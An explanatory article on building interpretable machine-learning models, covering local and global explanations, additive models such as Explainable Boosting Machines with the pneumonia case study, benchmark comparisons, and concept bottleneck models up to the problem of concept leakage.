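# Building AI models that explain themselves: transparent pipelines with local and global explanations

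## What it means to build explanation into a model

Interpretability, often called explainable AI, is the study of how to explain machine-learning models in terms people understand. Banks use these models to score loan applications and doctors use them to read scans, but calculating a single output can involve billions of numbers. Developers usually train a model for accuracy first, then look for an explanation with separate tools. They can instead choose the training data, the architecture (the layout of the calculation) and the training objective (the quantity that training minimises) so that parts of the finished model can serve as its explanation.

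Language software traditionally ran on rules, decision trees and logistic regression, whose workings a specialist can read, until neural networks overtook them in quality, according to *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020). The vocabulary has never quite settled. Witnesses to a 2017 House of Lords inquiry sometimes used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, according to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024).

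### How a network gets from input to output

A neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this over many layers. In a credit model, the inputs are named quantities such as income, debts or years in the current job. In a language model, the software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training.

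In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer then revises the vector at every position with the help of the vectors at other positions, so that the vector for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". These in-between vectors are the model's representations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the paper on a language model named Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, write the last step as

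ℓ_y = h · W_y

where h is the final representation at a position and W_y is the list of weights that belongs to a candidate token y. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The result, ℓ_y, is the token's logit, its score before scores become probabilities.

Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5) and the vocabulary has only two words, "loan" and "river". If the weights are (1, 0, 2) for "loan" and (0.5, 1, 0) for "river", the logits are 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 for "loan" and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for "river". To get probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives "loan" about 95% and "river" about 5%.

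The 2, the −1 and the 0.5 have no labels in this calculation. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. That penalty depends only on the output. If we mix the three coordinates of h by a rotation and apply the same rotation to every W_y, the logits stay exactly the same. So prediction error cannot favour a version of the model in which the first coordinate means "finance" over one in which it means nothing in particular. Either somebody has to work out the labels after training, or the training itself has to tie the numbers to them.

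### One decision and the general rule

Lenders in the United States, for example, must give reasons when they turn down a loan applicant, and a regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes sample letters for this. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) has a space for the reasons in the applicant's own case. The checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes temporary or irregular employment and an insufficient number of credit references. Form C-3 also describes, in general terms, a system that gives points to each item of information based on many earlier customers' repayment histories.

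The reasons given to the applicant are a local explanation because they explain why the model gave one particular output. The points system, if the lender wrote it out in full, would be a global explanation, which Danilevsky and colleagues define as an account of how the model makes predictions that does not depend on any particular input.

A lender might give 30 points for two years in one job, 25 for three credit references and 45 for low debts, and approve loans at 60 points or more. An applicant with low debts, a new job and one reference scores 45. Her local explanation is the two missing items and their point values, which show that either would have been enough. The global explanation is the whole table with its threshold. The applicant mostly needs her local explanation, but a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general needs the table. Anyone with the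 table can also derive every local explanation from it. With a neural network, it is seldom possible to derive a global explanation from local ones, and even a thousand explained refusals may not provide a rule for the next application.

Both kinds of explanation can be wrong about the model. Under US rules, as the CFPB (2024) described them, the reasons in a refusal letter must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Interpretability researchers call an explanation that meets this standard faithful. A letter may read well and still be unfaithful, for example if it cites irregular employment when the software marked the applicant down for her postcode. In principle, we can test the letter by changing the employment entry, running the model again, and comparing the new score with the one the letter would lead a reader to expect. An explanation is faithful if it correctly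 predicts the results of interventions like this one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues turn this idea into one of five formal conditions for a model that explains itself.

A faithful explanation can still mislead a reader who takes it for a fact about the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this is true even when the model predicts perfectly and the explanation matches the model perfectly, because neither shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) gives the example of a set of pictures where the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier may end up labelling anything orange as a basketball, and the explanation "it was orange" would then accurately describe how the classifier decides but not what makes something a basketball.

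### Explaining afterwards and explaining by design

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate tool applied to an ordinary model after training. One well-known tool, LIME, makes many random changes to an input, records the model's output each time, and fits a small, simple model that imitates the original near that input. The user then reads the small model as the explanation.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a causal test to decide whether a method is intrinsic, their word for built in, in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey presented at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A method is intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The lender's table meets this test, since removing the 30 points for steady employment changes some decisions.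 Editing the small imitation that LIME fitted has no effect on the large model's outputs, so LIME does not count as intrinsic.

The test is not sufficient, though, because every unit in an ordinary network also lies on the path of the computation, and changing it can alter the output too. A built-in design differs from an opaque one in that the parts on the path mean something to a person, and the test does not check for this. It also sets no minimum for how much of the output has to run through those parts. Some hybrid designs preserve accuracy by letting information bypass the interpretable part through a side channel. Gao and colleagues still classify these as intrinsic, but acknowledge that their explanations match the computation less closely.

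The survey sorts built-in designs for language models into five families, which overlap:

- Functional transparency means that the model consists of operations whose mathematical form a person can read, such as a sum of separate curves, one for each input.
- In concept alignment, training ties internal variables to ideas that people recognise, so that a single variable does not stand for several unrelated things at once.
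- Representational decomposability splits the representation into separate parts, so that a person can change one factor without disturbing the others.
- With explicit modularization, a router sends each input to a few of many specialised modules and leaves a path that people can trace.
- Latent sparsity induction keeps the layout of a standard network but pushes most of its connections or activations to zero during training, so that small circuits for particular tasks can form.

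Designs that rely on readable operations or human concepts can restrict what the model can express, and those that use routing or sparsity can be harder to train. Gao and colleagues note that researchers had tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

### Why post-hoc tools can mislead

The argument for building explanation into a model, despite the drawbacks, is that tools applied afterwards can mislead. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's representations to test whether they contain some property. If a probe can recover an applicant's age from the representations inside a credit network, the network contains that information but may not use it, and the credit score might stay the same if someone erased it. Probes also succeed where there is little to find. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite experiments in which untrained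 models, or models trained on randomised data, showed correlations with linguistic properties as high as those of properly trained models.

Gradients fail differently, because they describe only the effect of a tiny change in an input, which *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) calls an "infinitesimal perturbation". A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an input, and many tools present a steep slope as a sign of importance. Suppose a model adds points once income passes 35,000 and the applicant earns 30,000. The slope at 30,000 is zero, so income looks irrelevant, although a raise of 6,000 might have changed the decision. A gradient approximates the effect of a larger change well only where the model is close to a straight line, and ordinary training does not encourage that.

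One remedy is to make a larger change, such as deleting a word or blanking out a field, and measure how much the output changes. However, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. The measured difference then reflects both the importance of what was removed and the model's arbitrary behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and the user cannot separate the two. One way to address this is to include inputs with gaps in the training data, which already means changing how the model is made.

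A language model can also write out its reasons, often persuasively, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues object that ordinary training does not tie the written reasoning to the computation that produced the answer. They think all of these failures, including those of sparse autoencoders (a newer tool for decomposing representations), happen because the model's training never created the structure that the tool assumes. They also worry that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same input.

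This argument is about guarantees, so a post-hoc tool may still be right in a given case. Researchers can also intervene directly on components inside a trained network and measure the effect on its output, which Gao and colleagues accept as stronger evidence of local faithfulness. But many small causal findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Faithfulness matters less when people can check an explanation by other means. For example, a chemist who gets a hypothesis about a drug from a post-hoc tool can test it in the laboratory.

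### Neither camp has a guarantee

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that an explanation is not faithful just because it is built into a model. Their main objection is that designers usually constrain only one part of the model and leave the rest opaque. Andreas Madsen, the first author, later worked on Steerling-8B.

An explanation built into a model can still mislead, as attention in older recurrent language networks shows. An attention layer computes a weighted sum of representations, using weights that people can read and that causally affect the output. But a large weight on the fifth position did not reliably mean that the fifth word was important, as people assumed. The representation at that position came out of an opaque network, which could already have mixed in information from other words or moved the fifth word's information elsewhere. Neural modular networks have a similar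 weakness. They answer a question by running a readable program, with steps such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number", but each step is itself a black box, with little assurance that it does what its name suggests.

On the post-hoc side, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers propose a method, others debunk it, and a new one follows. It is impossible to prove that a good method will never turn up, but without guarantees, nobody could be sure of recognising one. Madsen and colleagues ask both camps to define faithfulness in specific, measurable terms and to measure it.

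*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats validating faithfulness as an open problem because researchers can assess it only through proxies, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Gao and colleagues concede that a sparse or modular structure does not ensure that its parts have a stable meaning, and that a built-in explanation can be plausible but false. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues limit their claim to specified questions about an output and do not extend it to every neuron. Calling a model "interpretable" is therefore not very informative without knowing which part of it the designers constrained, how much of the output passes through that part, and whether anyone has tested the explanation by intervening on the model.

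### Creation, deployment and exploration

A model's pipeline covers every stage from data preparation to inspection by outsiders, and it can be open or closed at three points.

Creation covers the data, the design and the training run. It is open to the extent that developers document and release them. Bhatt and colleagues count all of that as transparency, but warn that published code would not give most users an explanation they could follow. Deployment is the use of the model on real cases, and it is open when an output comes with a local explanation that reaches the person concerned. In exploration, people read the model's parts, change one, and compare the results. Global explanations mostly belong here.

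A model that is open in one respect may not be open in another. A developer can release the code, data and weights of an ordinary neural network, and still nobody can read its representations. A lender can use a legible points table and keep it secret. Size can also prevent people from exploring a model. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though each rule is plain.

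Of the 50 papers on explaining language models that Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed in 2020, 46 offered local explanations. This is weak evidence that researchers neglected global explanation, because the reviewers had set out to survey explanations of predictions and left general model behaviour outside their scope. Only one of the 50 papers offered an explanation that was both global and built into the model, which shows how early work on that combination was.

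The best early source on how organisations use explanations in practice is an interview study by Bhatt and colleagues, who spoke to roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Most deployed explanations went to the engineers who had built the models, to help with debugging, and few reached the people affected by the decisions. Organisations held back partly because the explanations often clashed with their own experts' judgement, and partly because some kinds were slow to compute or risked exposing private data. No interviewee reported deploying a global method, although the study concentrated on local ones.

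Explanation tools have since become routine in at least one industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method. The most common, at 72%, was feature importance. The survey describes it as a general ranking of a model's inputs, which makes it a modest kind of global explanation. Even so, 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the technology, while 34% reported a complete one. The main reason for the partial understanding was that many firms had bought models from other companies and understood them less well than the models they had developed themselves.

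## Additive models: one formula for both kinds of explanation

Generalized additive models (GAMs) work like the lender's points table, but they learn the points from data, and the points can follow a curve instead of a few fixed steps. They are designed for tabular data in which each column is a named feature, such as income or age.

### From straight lines to curves and pairs

Logistic regression, the traditional method for yes-or-no predictions, gives each numerical feature a single weight. An extra year of age then adds the same amount to the score at 30 as at 80. In 1986 Hastie and Tibshirani proposed replacing these straight lines with curves fitted to the data. Lou and colleagues added terms for pairs of features in 2013 and called the result GA2M. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the full formula is

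F(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Here x is the list of one person's features, and f0 is a baseline, the same for everyone. Each fi is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature at each of its values. Each fij gives the extra contribution of two features together, which people can view as a heat map.

For yes-or-no predictions, F is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The model converts F to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). When F is 0, the probability is 50%, and each increase of 1 in F multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

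The model includes pairs of features because a sum of single-feature curves cannot express an effect that depends on another feature. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports such an effect among pneumonia patients. The risk of dying rose with age for patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. A single age curve cannot rise for one group and fall for the other, so the model needs a term for age and cancer together.

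### Training one feature at a time

The best-known additive model today is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a fast version of GA2M that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft introduced in *InterpretML*. Boosting means building a model out of many small corrections, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones. In ordinary boosting, each correction is a small decision tree that can mix any features, so nobody can easily read the finished sum of trees. An EBM restricts each tree to one feature, or later to one pair. Training goes roughly as follows:

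1. The software sets the baseline from the overall rate in the training data and starts every curve at zero.
2. It fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. This fraction is the learning rate.
3. It does the same with the second feature and the errors that now remain, continues to the last feature, and starts again with the first. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommended 5,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01.
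4. Once the single curves are finished, it looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining errors, ranks them, and adds the best ones to the model. In the pneumonia study, Caruana and colleagues chose the number of pairs by testing on held-out data.
5. It repeats the training on random resamples of the data and averages the results (bagging). The spread between the resamples also provides error bars for the curves.

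The low learning rate divides credit among the features reasonably fairly. Suppose borrowers in new jobs default more often than the model currently predicts, by 0.5 on the scale of the errors. With a rate of 0.01, the first correction raises that part of the job curve by only 0.005. This leaves almost all of the error for other features to explain, so a feature does not get the credit just because it came first.

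Other additive models build the curves differently. *FlagGAM* (2026) builds them from simple rules and lists several designs that instead use a small neural network for each feature. In all of these models, a person can plot each feature's contribution separately.

### Reading one prediction off the curves

Suppose a bank uses an EBM to predict whether borrowers will default. About 10% of earlier borrowers did, which gives a baseline of −2.2. The model has three features (income, debts as a share of income, and years in the current job) and one pair. In this invented example, the first column of numbers shows the contributions for an applicant who has been in her job for one year, and the second shows what they would be after five years.

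| Term | Applicant's value | One year in job | Five years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | same for everyone | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Income | 30,000 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Debts | 45% of income | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Years in job | 1 or 5 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Debts and years in job together | 45%, with 1 or 5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Total log-odds** | | **−0.5** | **−1.5** |
| **Probability of default** | | **38%** | **18%** |

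The global explanation is the baseline with the three complete curves and the heat map. The applicant's local explanation is the column of values found at her position on each curve and on the heat map. The two explanations cannot disagree because both come from the one set of numbers the bank stores. The model also computes its prediction from those numbers, so the explanation passes the intervention test exactly. If we change the job entry to five years and run the model again, the log-odds fall by 1.0, which matches the table.

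Changing the years in the job affects two terms, so a reader who looks only at the job curve would wrongly expect a drop of 0.7. The contributions add up in log-odds, not percentage points, so a drop of 1 takes a person from 50% to 27%, but takes someone at 1.8% to 0.7%.

### The pneumonia study

An exact explanation of a model can reveal that the model has learned something dangerous. In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

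The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A model that used this pattern to decide on admissions could have sent the same patients home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care and so looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression for patient use instead of the neural networks.

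Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. Its 46 features include age, medical history, blood tests, and chest X-ray findings. They trained models on 9,847 patients, tested them on the other 4,352, and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Logistic regression scored 0.843, random forests 0.846, and boosted trees 0.849. The additive model scored 0.854 with one curve per feature and 0.858 with ten pairs of features added.

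That result shows that using a readable model sacrificed little accuracy on this dataset, but not that additive models are more accurate in general. The test set contained only about 470 deaths, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. The comparison also left out neural networks. In the 1990s they had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, which would put them about level with the best additive model.

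Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect again, this time in a graph that showed a lower risk score for patients with asthma. An expert could set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Training shifts every term to average zero across the patients, so the expert can delete one without distorting the overall level of the predictions. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would probably be worse, because the model could learn the same effect from correlated features such as wheezing.

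The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating. The curve for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120. The dataset had no recorded values in that range, apparently because the hospitals had treated those rates as normal and entered zero.

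A test score would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same special care as the training patients. Correcting the curve might even lower the score slightly. In a 2017 keynote, Caruana argued that even a medical model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 would be unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

### How InterpretML serves deployment and exploration

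Microsoft released the EBM in a free software package, also called InterpretML. After training, the command explain_global displays the model's curves, and explain_local displays the contributions for chosen individuals. The package also includes post-hoc tools such as LIME, so developers can compare the two approaches on the same data.

To make a prediction, the software looks up one value per term and adds them, which makes EBMs among the fastest models to run, according to Nori and colleagues. Training is somewhat slower than for similar methods. Explanations add almost no delay because calculating a prediction also produces its explanation. InterpretML also offers a differentially private version, which adds noise during training to limit what the model reveals about any one person.

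InterpretML's *Getting Started* guide trains an EBM on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It suggests looking at how the prediction changes with age, then checking the curves for race and gender for bias. This check is useful, but a flat curve for race does not rule out discrimination, because a feature that a reader might not think to check, such as occupation, could carry part of the same information.

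### Rudin's case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. She argued in 2019 that a black box whose explanations are always right is no longer a black box, and that people cannot trust explanations that are sometimes wrong. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) relays this argument from the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril.

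The second half of the dilemma is the more practical worry, because a refused applicant has no way to know whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones. However, people rely on medical tests with known error rates, and could in principle rely on explanations whose error rates are known. The dilemma is most persuasive where nobody has measured how often the explanations fail, or where the person affected is entitled to a correct one. It matters much less if an interpretable model is just as accurate, because there is then little reason to use the black box.

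Rudin thinks this is often so. In an August 2026 interview with Scallan, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she describes an early project to predict faults in New York's power grid from messy records, including cable data dating back to the 1880s. Her black-box models suggested repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could read them and help her correct both the models and the data, and the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes had been. This is a single case, reported by Rudin herself, but it shows how readability can improve accuracy by helping people correct the data, an effect that a benchmark with fixed data cannot measure.

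Rudin's general argument is that noisy data cannot support a very complex model. Data on loan defaults, reoffending and many medical outcomes are noisy because these outcomes depend partly on things that no dataset records. She and her collaborators have several proofs that, under general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones on noisy data.

The idea of a Rashomon set, a name the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed from the Japanese film, makes this more precise. For a given class of models and a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is at most ε above the lowest possible. Suppose the best model for a loan dataset is wrong on 20.0% of cases and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points. A list of seven readable conditions that is wrong on 20.3% belongs to the set. In a test on 1,000 applicants, chance alone could easily move either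 error rate by a percentage point, so the bank might not be able to tell which model was better.

When the set of good models is large, Rudin expects it to include some simpler models, and often some that meet extra requirements such as fairness constraints. A feature may be important in one good model and unimportant in another, so we need the whole set, not a single model, to judge its importance in general. Finding the whole set is hard, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, lists this among ten open technical challenges, along with making additive models sparser.

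Kayser-Bril suggests that lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He sees a commercial obstacle, because few customers will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their heads.

### Accuracy against the best tabular models

InterpretML's developers say that EBMs are about as accurate as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, two standard black-box methods that combine many decision trees. They base this on a comparison across five datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) provide a much broader test with *TabArena*, a public leaderboard of 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053.

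TabArena rates models by Elo, a system from chess. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of direct comparisons. The scale is fixed so that an untuned random forest scores 1,000. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November, gives full results for 99 entries. Each model in this selection combines several tuned versions, except Kumo-Tabular, which runs with its default settings.

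| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

EBMs are far better than linear models and somewhat better than random forests overall. The overall gap between EBMs and LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, implies that LightGBM would win about 71% of comparisons. EBMs do worse on regression (predicting a number) than on classification (choosing a category). The developers' claim is better supported without tuning, since the default EBM scores 1,192 in the same results, close to default LightGBM (1,184) and default XGBoost, another boosted-tree method (1,209). Tuning helps LightGBM much more than it helps EBMs.

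Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that has learned from many other tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. Models of this kind now hold the top places. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), also from November, puts a new version of another such model, LimiX-2, slightly ahead of Kumo-Tabular. The lead of about 700 points over the EBM implies a win in 98% of comparisons. Choosing an additive model therefore means giving up more predictive performance than it did in 2019, at least for small and medium-sized tables like those in TabArena.

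However, Elo counts wins, and a model can win often by tiny margins. TabArena also reports how much lower the best model's error is than a given model's, averaged over the datasets. The figure is about 21% for the EBM, 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. By this measure, EBMs are not far behind boosted trees but are substantially behind the best foundation models.

Rudin limits her claim to noisy, high-stakes problems, so these averages do not refute it. But they do mean that a bank or hospital cannot assume a readable model will be just as accurate. It can train both kinds on its own data and measure the difference. Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. GAMformer, which *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes as the first foundation model for GAMs, takes a dataset and estimates the additive curves in a single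 pass.

### When the curves stop being readable

Even an accurate additive model can be hard to interpret, for example when its features are correlated. Suppose a table contains both annual and monthly income. Because one determines the other, we can add any amount to the first curve and subtract it from the second without changing any prediction. The data determine the sum of the two curves but not how to divide it. An EBM tends to split the contribution between them, so a low income that would have contributed +0.8 as one feature may appear as two contributions of +0.4. If high debts contribute +0.5, they would then rank first among the applicant's reasons, although the predictions are the same.

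Both versions of the explanation describe their own model correctly, but people can draw the wrong conclusions from them. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, and that retraining the model with related features added or removed would change some of them. Their age curve for pneumonia has small jumps at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement or changes in insurance, but the researchers could not rule out overfitting or the influence of other variables.

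Pairs make the ambiguity worse because part of a feature's own curve can move into the heat map of a pair that includes it. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Shree Charran, 2023) reports that EBMs can select spurious pairs involving redundant features, or let one feature dominate all the pairs. Alternative feature selection methods improved accuracy and made the selections more stable on three datasets.

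The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of features. The 46 pneumonia features allow 1,035 pairs, of which the model used ten. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features, which allow almost eight million pairs. Their model was about as accurate as boosted trees (0.783 against 0.784), but it had 4,456 terms, and anyone using it is unlikely to study a graph for each one. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, but acknowledge that no single measure of importance is best.

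The local explanations were much more manageable, since typically fewer than 100 terms were relevant to any one patient. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, mainly because of 40 earlier inpatient visits, 19 of them in the past year. For another high-risk patient, the top six terms were all drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of its treatment, and together they more than tripled the odds of returning. A doctor could understand either explanation without reading the whole model.

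Additive models fail more completely on images and text. One pixel's brightness is almost no evidence of whether a scan shows a tumour, and if the patient moves slightly, the same tissue appears at different pixels. Plotting one curve per pixel would explain the model faithfully, but nobody could use the explanation, and the model would be inaccurate because shapes depend on many pixels at once. Words have more meaning on their own, but "good" contributes something different after "not", and longer sentences involve interactions among more than two words. Gao and colleagues conclude that traditional additive models were not expressive enough for complex language tasks. One remedy is to have a neural network turn the pixels or words into named concepts, which a simpler model can then add up.

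## Concept bottlenecks: predictions that pass through named ideas

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. First, a neural network scores an image or text on concepts that people chose in advance, such as "bone spur" for a knee X-ray. A second model, often a weighted sum, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Ordinary neural networks soon overtook early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its current name and a simple way to convert an existing network. Developers resize one layer to have one unit per concept, then add a training penalty that ties each unit to its concept.

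### Two steps and two losses

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The encoder g turns an input x into a list of concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into an answer. Each training example needs the input, the correct label, and the correct value of every concept. The concept loss measures how far g's scores are from the true concept values, and the label loss measures how far the answer is from the correct label. Developers can combine the two in three ways:

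- Independent training fits g to the true concepts and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. Only when the model is in use does f receive g's imperfect scores.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predicted scores, so f can learn to allow for errors that g often makes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A large λ puts the concepts first. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose concept units could mean anything.

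The researchers tested all three on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten clinical concepts such as narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The knee column gives the root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake, measured in grades.

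| Training | Knee error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists use these ten concepts when they grade arthritis, so the list probably left out little that mattered. On the bird task, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, while the other two methods fell more than six points short of it.

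The bottleneck models also got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. When Koh and colleagues trained probes to find the attributes inside the ordinary network, the error was 9%. In another test, they pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and changed the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the encoder was less likely to rely on any one of them.

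### Reading and correcting a prediction

If f is a weighted sum, readers can interpret the model like the additive models above, with concepts in place of table columns. Suppose a simplified knee model predicts whether a patient has severe arthritis, and a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image and changes the bone spur score from 0.8 to 0.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | After correction |
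|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Narrow joint space | 2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Bone spur | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| **Log-odds** | | | **+1.1** | **−0.1** |
| **Probability** | | | **75%** | **48%** |

The baseline and the weights are the global explanation, and the contributions are the local explanation for this patient. Both cover only the second step. The table shows how much a bone spur counts, but not why the encoder, which does most of the computing, found one in the pixels.

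Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, such as everything about wing colour. The bird result is optimistic because it assumes that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

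The knee model used a small neural network for f. When the researchers replaced it with a weighted sum, which is easier to read, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. Independent training gave the best results when every knee concept had been corrected, but slightly worse results than the other methods when none had been.

Real users do not behave like the simulation. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people to spot fraudulent emails or tell two species of sparrow apart. Some worked alone, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change those concepts. The model was right on 80% of the items.

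| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of support were too small to be statistically significant. About a third of the people who could change a concept never did. When they are excluded, accuracy on the sparrows in the last row rises to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. The people who remain may have been more motivated, but excluding the inactive users made no such difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues think it matters that anyone can check whether a bird has a striped chest, whereas "time pressure" in an email is partly a matter of opinion. Just seeing the concepts did help with emails when the model was wrong, with 68% of answers still right, compared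 with 55% when people saw only the model's answer.

### Leakage

One of Koh and colleagues' knee models got slightly worse when they replaced its predicted concept scores with the true values. They had trained it jointly with a λ of only 0.01, and its scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after. Later researchers called this problem leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself.

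*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot separate them. Suppose joint training produces an encoder that gives cats 0.93 for fur and 0.61 for tail, and dogs 0.61 for fur and 0.93 for tail. All four scores round to a correct "yes". If f computes the log-odds of "cat" as 20 × fur − 20 × tail, a cat gets +6.4, which is a 99.8% probability of "cat", and a dog gets −6.4, which is 0.2%.

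The training objective favors the leaky scores. With the usual penalty of −log p, perfect scores of 1 and 1 have no concept loss, but they give f no way to tell the labels apart, so the label loss is 0.69. The leaky scores have a concept loss of 0.57 and almost no label loss, so their total loss is lower even at λ = 1. At λ = 0.01, their total loss is below 0.01.

The explanation for the cat now counts its tail as evidence against its being a cat. An accurate correction can also make a right answer wrong. If the owner sets the tail score to 1 because the cat certainly has a tail, the log-odds drop to −1.4 and the probability of "cat" falls to 20%.

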